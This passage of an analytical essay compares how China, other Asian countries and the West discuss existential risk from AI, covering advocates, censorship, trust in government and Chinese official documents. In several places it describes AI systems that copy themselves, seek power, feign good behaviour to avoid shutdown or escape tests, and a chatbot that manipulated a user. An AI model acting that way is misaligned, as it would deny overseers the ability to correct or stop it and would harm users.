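The main open letters would be a natural way to compare how many advocates Asia and the West have, but reliable counts of Asian signatories are lacking. Zeng signed both the 2023 call for a pause in large AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, also signed the statement. A count would have to allow for how the letters spread. American organisations wrote them in English and circulated them first among people they knew, so a short list of Japanese names might show only that few Japanese scientists received them.

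Official nominations are more evenly spread, but they don't measure who issues public warnings. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including China, India, Indonesia and Japan, nominated representatives to advise on the latest international expert report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio (2026). The representatives gave technical comments and didn't endorse any policy. A nominee could comment on the report's treatment of loss of control without ever discussing the subject in public.

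### What company leaders talk about

The regional difference is probably greatest among company leaders. Parekh compared the public writings and remarks of prominent Western AI figures with four Chinese examples and concluded that Chinese leaders were not writing the same kind of essay. Nearly all the Western figures named loss of control as the main danger, except for Mark Zuckerberg, who feared concentrated power, and Yann LeCun, who thought talk of doom was itself harmful. The Americans who gave a date expected very powerful AI within ten years, while none of the Chinese examples included a date.

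In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) contrasts Musk, who predicts a world without work or money, with two Chinese tech leaders. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, tells every interviewer that he builds humanoid robots because it makes money.

Chinese companies do some of the same safety work as Western ones but publish less of it. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, writes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme dangers but does not publish the results. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first to sign safety commitments. South Korea's Samsung and Naver also signed, but no Japanese or Indian company did. Lee gives a practical reason for Chinese companies' reticence. A model that writes something politically forbidden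 can quickly ruin the company that made it, so managers worry about that before they worry about existential risk.

Chinese AI companies may also issue fewer warnings because they are behind American ones. The analyst Li Yong gave this explanation in an article by Chen Yuli (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？* ("AI doom has America in uproar. Why is China so quiet?"). In Li's view, Chinese companies are mostly catching up and applying AI in ordinary industries, so they focus on problems they can already see, such as illegal content and data leaks. Executives also have less reason to describe their own models as frightening when those models trail the best American ones.

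That excuse is becoming less convincing. By November 2026 Chinese executives were talking freely about AI that improves itself, the step after which, in the usual argument, people may lose control. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, jacquesthibs (2026) suspects that Chinese companies now expect AI to match people but not to far surpass them. If so, they can pursue self-improvement as an engineering goal without seeing it as a threat to humanity.

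Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, broke the silence in September 2026 with a blog post that went viral. He expected AI to write specialised code as well as he does within a year, and felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He foresaw either communism or a world in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves, but cut short his description of the communist future because he feared censors would block the post. Zhang translated the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). It is as despairing as Coxon's resignation, but Liu worried about who would own the machines and wanted powerful AI to be cheap and open to everyone, whereas Coxon thought nobody could build it safely yet.

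Chinese staff may also have less need to go public, because regulators are supposed to learn about models through mandatory filings. Companies in China must file their chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, and 748 services had done so by the end of 2025. Chen concedes that outsiders find it hard to verify what the companies do after filing. Li argues that in the United States the people who understand the dangers best work inside private companies. American officials therefore depend on whistleblowers, reporters, hearings and lawsuits to find out what is going on.

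### "Control, not consent"

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, attributes the Chinese public's quietness to "control, not consent". She argues that the government suppresses the people and groups who would otherwise object.

Censors remove some criticism of AI. They have deleted articles that warned that China could become an "AI island" cut off from foreign tools, and others that said AI would lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. When she later warned that a national internet identity system would extend state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

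China also lacks independent organisations that could turn private worries into public pressure. In the US, unions, parents' groups, environmental campaigners and digital rights lawyers all press AI companies. Under Xi Jinping, the Chinese government has crushed such independent groups and imprisoned human rights lawyers. People can complain online about fraud or lost jobs, but they can't easily organise.

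Chinese executives have seen what happens to colleagues who seem too independent. Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators and then largely disappeared from public view for five years. More recently, the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to the American company Meta. These cases give founders good reason to talk about their products and leave discussion of humanity's future to the Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that the Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists.

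Some of the enthusiasm may also be politeness. In a Chinese office, calling AI exciting shows that a person is keeping up, and admitting to dread can make them seem behind the times. Workers who are used to expressing enthusiasm to their boss may do the same with pollsters.

Americans, by contrast, can express their unease about AI in terms that public figures have already made familiar. A bookkeeper in Ohio who feels vaguely threatened by AI can repeat what a Nobel laureate or a senator has said about human extinction, and strangers will know what she means. A bookkeeper in Wuhan may be just as anxious, but she has no equivalent public argument to join, so her worry remains a private one about her own job.

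Wang's account explains the lack of organised opposition to AI in China very well, but it explains the lack of existential-risk framing less well. Her examples of censorship concern surveillance, foreign software and artists' livelihoods, not human extinction, and the businessmen got into trouble over financial regulation and a foreign takeover. Most of the American groups she lists don't campaign about extinction either. If Chinese parents could sue chatbot companies, newspapers would carry more stories about harm to children, but not necessarily more about human extinction.

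### What Chinese readers can find

The main evidence against censorship as the explanation is a study of Chinese responses to four Western essays about superintelligence. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) draws on 61 mainland sources about the essays, which include Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* and *AI 2027*, a scenario of an American-Chinese race to superintelligence. All four essays appeared to be freely accessible in China. About 85 percent of the sources reported them neutrally, and many took them seriously. One user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

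Writers and editors did omit or soften some political material. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. A financial news service published almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Another translator replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". The fellow thought that individual writers and editors mostly made these choices themselves, without orders from the state.

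Readers got the argument that AI could kill everyone, but not the argument that China's government makes the danger worse. If the authorities wanted to keep the idea of extinction from the public, they would have removed the first argument instead.

The study can't show how common such articles are, because the fellow searched for coverage of these four essays and did not compare it with all Chinese news about AI. *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology* probably had more than a million readers each, a small audience in a country with over a billion internet users. All four essays came from the West. Chinese writers had summarised foreign warnings carefully but had written few of their own, as the supply explanation would predict.

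Chen's article on Huxiu is an example of what a mainland outlet can publish. Chen told readers about Coxon, Hubinger's estimate and several earlier resignations, asked why China had no whistleblowers, and listed weaknesses in both countries' systems.

The Chinese state also issues popular AI warnings, about more immediate dangers. In March 2026, officials warned that criminals could hijack the popular AI agent OpenClaw. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's lobster symbol. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the manual got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. That audience is comparable in size to the entire Chinese readership of *AI 2027*. Chinese people evidently read and share warnings about AI, but the most prominent ones come from the security services and are about hackers and misinformation.

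Control may therefore matter mostly because it limits who can be an advocate. China has experts who warn officials but almost nobody who can campaign among the public. Yao and Zeng can speak of extinction at official conferences because they are eminent scientists whom the government trusts. Tse can run a safety organisation and hold advisory posts. Students who wanted to march outside DeepSeek's offices would have no such protection. Nor could a Californian foundation easily fund them, because since 2017 foreign charities have needed an official sponsor and police approval to work in China.

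### Free countries with few advocates

India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are the best test of whether censorship explains the difference, because journalists and campaigners there are much freer than in China, although Indian officials order some posts and articles removed. A Japanese professor who predicted human extinction from AI would risk little more than ridicule. If these countries' news also rarely mentions existential risk, something other than censorship must be responsible.

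Comparable counts exist only for India, where newspapers reported fewer AI harms of every kind than American ones did. But India seems to import much of its discussion of extreme risks. In February 2026, AI Safety Connect held a meeting in New Delhi during the government's AI summit, with Stuart Russell, from California, as one of the main speakers. The group meets twice a year, at AI summits and at the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Indian reporters could cover such warnings that week, but for the rest of the year they would need sources in Delhi or Bengaluru.

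South Korea fits the supply explanation best. South Koreans tell pollsters that they take the risk of extinction seriously, yet business is the most common topic in Korean news about generative AI. People can take a risk seriously even if nobody around them is campaigning about it. The Korean government has also shown interest, by hosting the 2024 summit and giving its safety institute responsibility for loss-of-control risks.

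Japan is harder to interpret because it has few advocates warning of existential risk, and its public also takes little interest in AI of any kind. Even if Japan had a figure like Eliezer Yudkowsky, a Tokyo editor might ignore him because readers would skip the story. A shortage of advocates and a lack of public interest would each lead to the same coverage, so only a change in one of them could show which matters more.

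Comparing Taiwan with the mainland could help separate the effects of censorship from those of language and culture, since most Taiwanese read Chinese, share much of the mainland's philosophical heritage and have a free press. A researcher could repeat the study of the four essays with Taiwanese sources. If Taiwanese writers covered the essays far more often relative to their numbers, and kept the passages about the Communist Party, mainland controls would be the likely reason. If they kept the passages but wrote about extinction no more often, the shortage of local advocates would be a better explanation. Tang's signature on the extinction statement shows that a senior Taiwanese official could endorse the warning in public, but it is weak evidence of how the country's newspapers cover the subject.

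Political freedom isn't always necessary for experts to discuss loss of control over AI, because a state that wants this discussion can support it. Singapore's government restricts protest and the press more than Japan's or Taiwan's does, but it sponsors research on AI safety, hosts international meetings and gives organisations such as Concordia a convenient base.

The Middle East fits the explanation less well. Existential risk made up a larger share of AI coverage there than in North America, although the region has few organisations that campaign on the subject. Perhaps its English-language newspapers reprint many British and American reports. If so, local advocates matter less than access to foreign news, and an Indian or Singaporean newspaper could print as many warnings as a London one if its editors wanted to. A researcher could test this by checking whom the stories quote and when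 they appear. If foreign news drives coverage, articles about extinction published in Seoul or Dubai should quote mostly Americans and Britons, and should appear within days of events such as Coxon's resignation.

The explanation also doesn't account for why so few organisations formed in Asia. Luck and money are part of the answer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky happened to work in Oxford and California, wrote in English, and lived near people who later became very rich from technology and cared about their ideas. Organisations may also do better where the public is already receptive, in which case the shortage of advocates would be partly a result of public attitudes rather than a cause of them. But both men started years before most people in Britain or America took any interest in the subject.

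Volunteers are trying to make more warnings about AI available in China. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026), another LessWrong post, mentions several recent projects to translate writing on rationality and AI safety into Chinese. alkjash, who left China at age four, expects cultural differences to get in the way. Kyle Chan is more hopeful that China can adopt a concern that began elsewhere. His *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe sincerely in the danger of climate change after a turning point in the late 2000s. He thinks AI safety could follow the same path, provided that officials see it as their own problem rather than a foreign demand.

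## Confidence in state control and distrust of American warnings

People who have heard that AI could end humanity may still dismiss the warning because they trust their government to keep AI under control or suspect that the Americans issuing the warning have something to gain. Writers on China often mention both beliefs. Distrust of American motives probably weakens the warnings there, but it has little bearing on Japan or South Korea. Confidence in the state is a weaker explanation, because people in countries with higher trust in government don't worry less about AI, and China's own regulators have described an AI that copies itself and competes with people for control.

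### Trust in government

In spring 2025 Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI published the results in its 2026 AI Index. The table shows some of them alongside GlobeScan's figures from the same year for young adults who call AI's dangers "very serious".

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI | AI's dangers "very serious" (young adults) |
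|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 30% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 39% |
| Thailand | 70% | 12% |
| India | 65% | 40% |
| Italy | 50% | 13% |
| Germany | 49% | 24% |
| Netherlands | 48% | 16% |
| South Korea | 46% | 21% |
| Australia | 46% | 34% |
| France | 42% | 18% |
| Britain | 39% | 30% |
| Japan | 32% | 12% |
| United States | 31% | 40% |

The trust figures only partly fit the argument. Average trust in government across all 30 countries was 54 percent. Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia (73 percent), Thailand and India were all above the average, and most Western countries were below it. But the Japanese trust their government about as little as Americans do, and South Koreans trust theirs exactly as much as Australians do.

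Across these 13 countries, worry rises slightly with trust (a correlation of about 0.2), rather than falling as it would if trust made people calmer. Chance could easily produce a correlation that small. Indians are twice as likely as Americans to trust their government on AI, yet young people in the two countries are equally worried.

Some of the trust reported in India and Indonesia may be acquiescence bias, which responses to Ipsos' asteroid question suggested was strong in both countries. Singapore's figure is more reliable. Question wording also affects the results. When Pew asked Americans whether they trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*, 44 percent said they did, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey.

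People who trust their government to regulate AI can also want it to be strict. Ipsos and Google asked people whether it was more important to advance fields such as medicine through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. According to Stanford HAI, respondents in most countries leaned towards innovation, but India was one of the few countries where they leaned towards regulation.

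Commentators make this argument most often about China, which the published trust figures do not cover. The claim that Chinese people are calm about AI because they trust the state therefore relies mostly on interviews and reporters' impressions.

### Pulling the plug

Lily Kuo gave the plainest version of that claim in a September 2026 report for The New York Times, which The Straits Times reprinted. In the scene she described, Beijing pulls the plug, blacks out the internet and makes arrests.

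The Chinese state has unusual powers to act quickly, and it is adding rules for emergencies. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. If an agent at a Shanghai bank started moving money without permission and staff noticed within the hour, an official could order the bank to switch it off, and engineers could restore the accounts. Because the Chinese government can give such an order without going to court, it may well handle this kind of accident better than the American government would.

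People who fear extinction expect a very capable system to foresee a shutdown and prevent it, perhaps by behaving well until it has copied itself elsewhere. Shutting it down then works only if officials notice in time, know where every copy is running and can reach all of them.

Some of those machines would probably be abroad. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, and Global Times puts the total at more than 10 billion downloads. Police in Beijing can't confiscate a copy on a server in Brazil, or arrest the staff of an American laboratory that has lost control of its own system. Cutting off the internet would also do more harm as AI spreads. If China meets its AI+ targets for 2030, an official who responded to an ambiguous alarm by ordering a shutdown might close clinics and stop taxis.

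It is therefore reasonable to trust the state to deal with accidents and with criminals inside China. But trusting it to prevent a loss of control means assuming that people could still stop the system, which is the point in dispute. Anyone who defends that assumption by saying that AI will never be clever enough to evade a determined government is reassured mainly by doubts about AI's abilities, rather than by the government's powers.

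If ordinary Chinese people are sure that the state could switch off any AI, they are more confident than the regulators who would have to do it. In a safety framework from September 2024, Chinese regulators wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. The state might not be able to switch off an AI like that.

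### Whether the West has lost faith in itself

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, James Lewis asks instead why Westerners are so alarmed. He calls the idea that AI threatens human existence "nonsense with no basis in fact".

One of Lewis's reasons is a loss of faith in the ability of democratic societies to manage themselves. He thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and defeats in the Middle East undermined Americans' belief that anyone can manage change. He also blames nuclear weapons, which gave films and novels a lasting story about science destroying the world, and the internet, where frightening stories attract the biggest audiences.

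This could help explain why Americans are receptive to warnings. A person who watched regulators miss the banking crisis has some reason to doubt that they will catch a dangerous AI. But it doesn't explain Japan, where people trust their government on AI as little as Americans do but are among the least likely to call AI's dangers very serious. The timing is also a problem, because the recent fall in Americans' opinion of AI came long after the failures Lewis lists. He could reply that lost faith makes people ready to panic and that some later event triggers the panic, but he would then have to explain that event too.

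Lewis supports his dismissal with a list of predicted catastrophes that never happened, including the mass famines and overpopulation that writers forecast in the 1960s and 1970s. Failed predictions are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they can't show that the next prediction is wrong. Lewis accepts that nuclear war once posed an existential risk, so he agrees that a technology can create one. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes "no basis in fact" harder to defend, although an agent escaping from a test is very far from human extinction.

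### What Americans stand to gain

The case for distrusting American warnings begins with who would benefit from them. The United States leads in AI, so a slowdown that bound its rivals would preserve its lead. Within the industry, costly safety rules would hurt small companies and makers of free models more than the established laboratories. Even a warning that changes no laws could help the company that issues it, because saying that a product might end civilisation implies that it is very powerful.

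The essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September 2026 gave Chinese readers good grounds for all three suspicions. He called for a slowdown and said that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. In the same essay, he urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to crack down on distillation, in which one company trains its model on answers from another company's model. He thought these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

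Critics interviewed by the newspaper saw a contradiction between asking China to cooperate and trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, thought Amodei was protecting his company from cheap Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that when people see AI as decisive for civilisation, an AI company starts to look like "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises.

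The distrust predated the essay. In June, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily had published *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in which staff reporters attacked an Anthropic policy paper that advised Washington to take tougher measures to slow Chinese AI.

Westerners also accuse American AI companies of issuing warnings out of self-interest, and Global Times filled much of its article with American and British sceptics. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei wanted to concentrate "enormous technological and economic power" in Anthropic, and the Associated Press pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. The same accusation has appeared in *The Atlantic*. The difference is probably that American readers also hear from politicians and scientists who defend the warnings, while the Chinese state press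 put the accusation in its headlines.

### From doomsday report to "Cold War playbook"

The Chinese reaction hardened within a week. On 10 September, Guangming Online, a state news site, carried the Global Times report on the three Anthropic researchers' "Doomsday Warning". In Cowhig's translation, the report opens with a fairly straight summary of an American news story and no talk of plots against China.

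Two days later Amodei published his essay, and by 14 September Global Times had run an editorial that called it a "Cold War playbook". The editors said his real aim was to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global rule-making, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). That day a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder good AI governance. The technology analyst Lian Jye Su said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms and that it regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

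The order of events suggests that Amodei's demand for export controls bothered Chinese editors much more than the researchers' fear of extinction did. The editorial even used that fear to argue against excluding China, which it said would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". This suggests that the editors thought those risks were real.

Some Chinese experts take the strategic reading much further, applying it even to Americans who oppose a slowdown. President Trump and senior Republicans rejected a slowdown, and Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), experts told Global Times that both camps in the American debate wanted to contain China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said of American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

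Ma may be right about the companies. But if calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as proof of containment, it is hard to think of anything an American could say that would count against it. A better test would be an offer that puts the Americans at a disadvantage, such as a pause that binds their own laboratories first, with inspections and no new export controls. If Chinese commentators dismissed that too, the terms of Amodei's proposal would not fully explain their distrust.

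Other writers treat the American argument mainly as a contest for power. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes companies, investors and campaigners fighting over who gets to define "safety", while the public has no say. Cai, however, calls for China and the United States to build practical guardrails together because their race and their risks are increasingly intertwined (*Shared safety responsibility*, a China Daily article shared by Fudan University).

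### A self-interested warning can still be true

Knowing why someone issues a warning helps us judge how much weight to give their word, but not whether the danger exists. For example, a company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, even though fire is a real danger.

Simple arithmetic shows how much distrust is justified. Suppose a reader in Chengdu thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, then hears an expert say it is.

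- If the expert is impartial, they might issue the warning 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. The reader's estimate should rise from 10 to 50 percent.
- If the expert profits from alarm, they might issue the warning 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. The estimate should rise only to about 11 percent.

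The reader can therefore reasonably ignore the second expert, but has no reason to become less worried than before. Distrust would justify becoming less worried only if companies were more likely to warn of a danger when it wasn't real than when it was.

Some warnings also come from people with less to gain. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to issue his warning. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, two of China's most eminent AI scientists, have spoken publicly about human extinction and have no obvious interest in protecting an American lead. Even Liu Shaoshan, who accused AI companies of exaggerating, told Global Times that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

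The mathematician Michael Edesess rejects the warning more directly, arguing in China Daily that it is mistaken. In *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’*, Edesess (2026) discusses a chatbot that declared its love for a New York Times reporter and urged him to leave his wife. He points out that the chatbot had learned from a great deal of text, which would include romance novels, and that it produced a likely continuation of the conversation. In his view it did "precisely what it was designed to do", so there was nothing sinister to explain.

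His account of the chatbot is sensible but not very reassuring, because Microsoft hadn't wanted it to try to break up users' marriages. The usual argument for existential risk likewise assumes only that a system with no sinister motive could follow its training to a result its developers didn't want, as the agent in the racing game did.

Distrust of American motives also explains less in other Asian countries than it does in China. Japan and South Korea are American allies, and export controls aimed at China don't threaten them in the same way. India has more reason for suspicion, given its government's complaint about a few dominant global companies. But the published examples of people interpreting American warnings as strategic are overwhelmingly Chinese. This distrust may help explain how Chinese newspapers received the warnings of September 2026, but it can't explain why business dominates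 Korean coverage of AI.

### From "cannot be ruled out" to human survival

Chinese officials were writing about loss of control well before September 2026, but their earliest statements were vague enough to cover almost any risk. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a diplomatic text addressed to other governments, called AI's risks "unpredictable" and said that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity".

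The regulator's safety frameworks, which are meant mainly for companies and technical experts, are much more specific. The 2024 framework included a scenario in which a self-replicating AI competes with people for control. In September 2025 the regulator added a scenario in which an AI's intelligence makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap", after which the AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. Existential-risk framing therefore appeared on a Chinese government website a year before Amodei's essay.

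The regulator published a third version in September 2026. According to Thorbecke, officials described a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and called for vigilance about whether it could exceed human control. They also released an English version, which Thorbecke thinks was clearly meant for Western readers. That is a reason for some caution, because Beijing's warnings may be self-interested too. A government that wants a seat at international meetings benefits from sounding responsible.

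Rules that burden Chinese companies, such as the May guidelines on agents, are better evidence of sincerity. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside poisoned data and software flaws, so the phrase may refer to ordinary malfunctions. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments.

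Xi Jinping's own statements are more ambiguous. In April 2025 he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leaders. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) emphasised self-reliance and practical uses. People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) ("Using high-level security to safeguard high-quality AI development") quotes him on the need to study and prevent AI's potential risks to protect the people's interests and national security. Threats to either need not involve a superintelligence. His warning to Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control" could refer to one, but it could also refer to fraud, unemployment or rumours.

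In July 2026 he told a more international audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". He also asked, "When machines begin to think, how should humans live with them?" This is the closest he has come in public to the questions that worry people in California. He asked it alongside questions about algorithms in decision-making and technology that challenges ethics, without committing himself to any particular fear.

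In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, carried a much blunter essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks, so the essay signals that they may take the subject seriously, though few other people choose to read the journal.

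### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September 2026 is the main evidence on the other side. As minister of state security, Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. He began with Xi's instructions on AI, and in Cowhig's translation he calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". His list of dangers is available in Chinese in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks and challenges"). In his order, they are:

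1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" against the Chinese system.
2. New models find software flaws and write attack code so well that hacking becomes cheap and automatic. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies collect state, commercial and personal data with AI, and careless Chinese users send them more. OpenClaw appears here.
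4. Countries with a lead in AI invoke national security to restrict exports and monopolise technical standards.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions leave officials unsure who is responsible, and the law falls behind.
6. AI changes warfare by improving intelligence, targeting and decisions.

In nearly every item, people cause the harm, and most of those people are foreign. The fifth item comes closest to describing a problem with AI itself, but it concerns bias and legal responsibility, not a machine that resists shutdown. The fourth puts the strategic reading of American policy on an official list of AI risks. A Western list would be unlikely to include another country's export controls.

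This doesn't mean that the Chinese government is unworried about loss of control. Chen listed the dangers that fall to his ministry, which catches spies and protects the political system. His essay appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a journal run by the same regulator that had put self-replicating AI into its safety frameworks. There was no sign that he had timed it to answer the American calls for a slowdown, according to Сизов (2026), in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. The essay does show that a senior security official, writing for other officials, didn't include human extinction among the dangers he put first.

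### Talks between Trump and Xi

The two governments discussed AI at the highest level twice in the autumn of 2026. Their September summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke doubts it will help much, since the two sides would use it only after something had gone wrong. During the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the Pentagon tried a similar crisis line and Beijing declined the call.

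Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to a December column by Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account repeated that AI must stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

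Bessent's account suggests that Xi's favourite phrase, "human control", may also mean that an officer approves each missile strike. Two governments could agree on that without either believing that AI might escape human control altogether. The talks show that both leaders consider AI worth discussing at a summit, but they are weak evidence that either fears extinction.

### What reached the public

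If most Chinese people hear about official concern over loss of control at all, they seem to hear it as advice about cybersecurity. The regulator released its 2026 framework during a national cybersecurity week that opened in Jinan on 14 September. Visitors could go to a "network security clinic", meet digital copies of people and watch a drone show, according to a commentary on Guangming Online. The commentator praised the framework as a good prescription for network security and didn't mention AI escaping control.

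Xi's question about thinking machines was treated similarly. It opens *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (People's Daily, November 2026), an article whose title is about building a "people's line of defence" for cybersecurity.

Chen's essay spread faster. The business magazine Caixin covered it the same evening in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) ("State security minister writes on AI governance"), and financial websites reported his six risks the next day. Readers of this coverage learned about deepfakes, hackers and spies.

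Nobody has published a count of how often Chinese newspapers or social media users discussed losing control of AI before and after these statements. A researcher could search for mentions of it in the months around each framework, Xi's Shanghai speech and the *Qiushi* essay, and check whether the articles quote Chinese officials or Americans. If mentions rose only after events in California, the official texts would have had little effect on public discussion. The *Qiushi* essay is the most interesting case because editors watch the journal for signs of what they may safely print. Its effects could take months to appear.

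Chinese officials can reach a mass audience when they want to, as the Ministry of State Security did with its OpenClaw manual. They have so far made no comparable effort to tell the public about self-replicating AI, which their own safety frameworks discuss.
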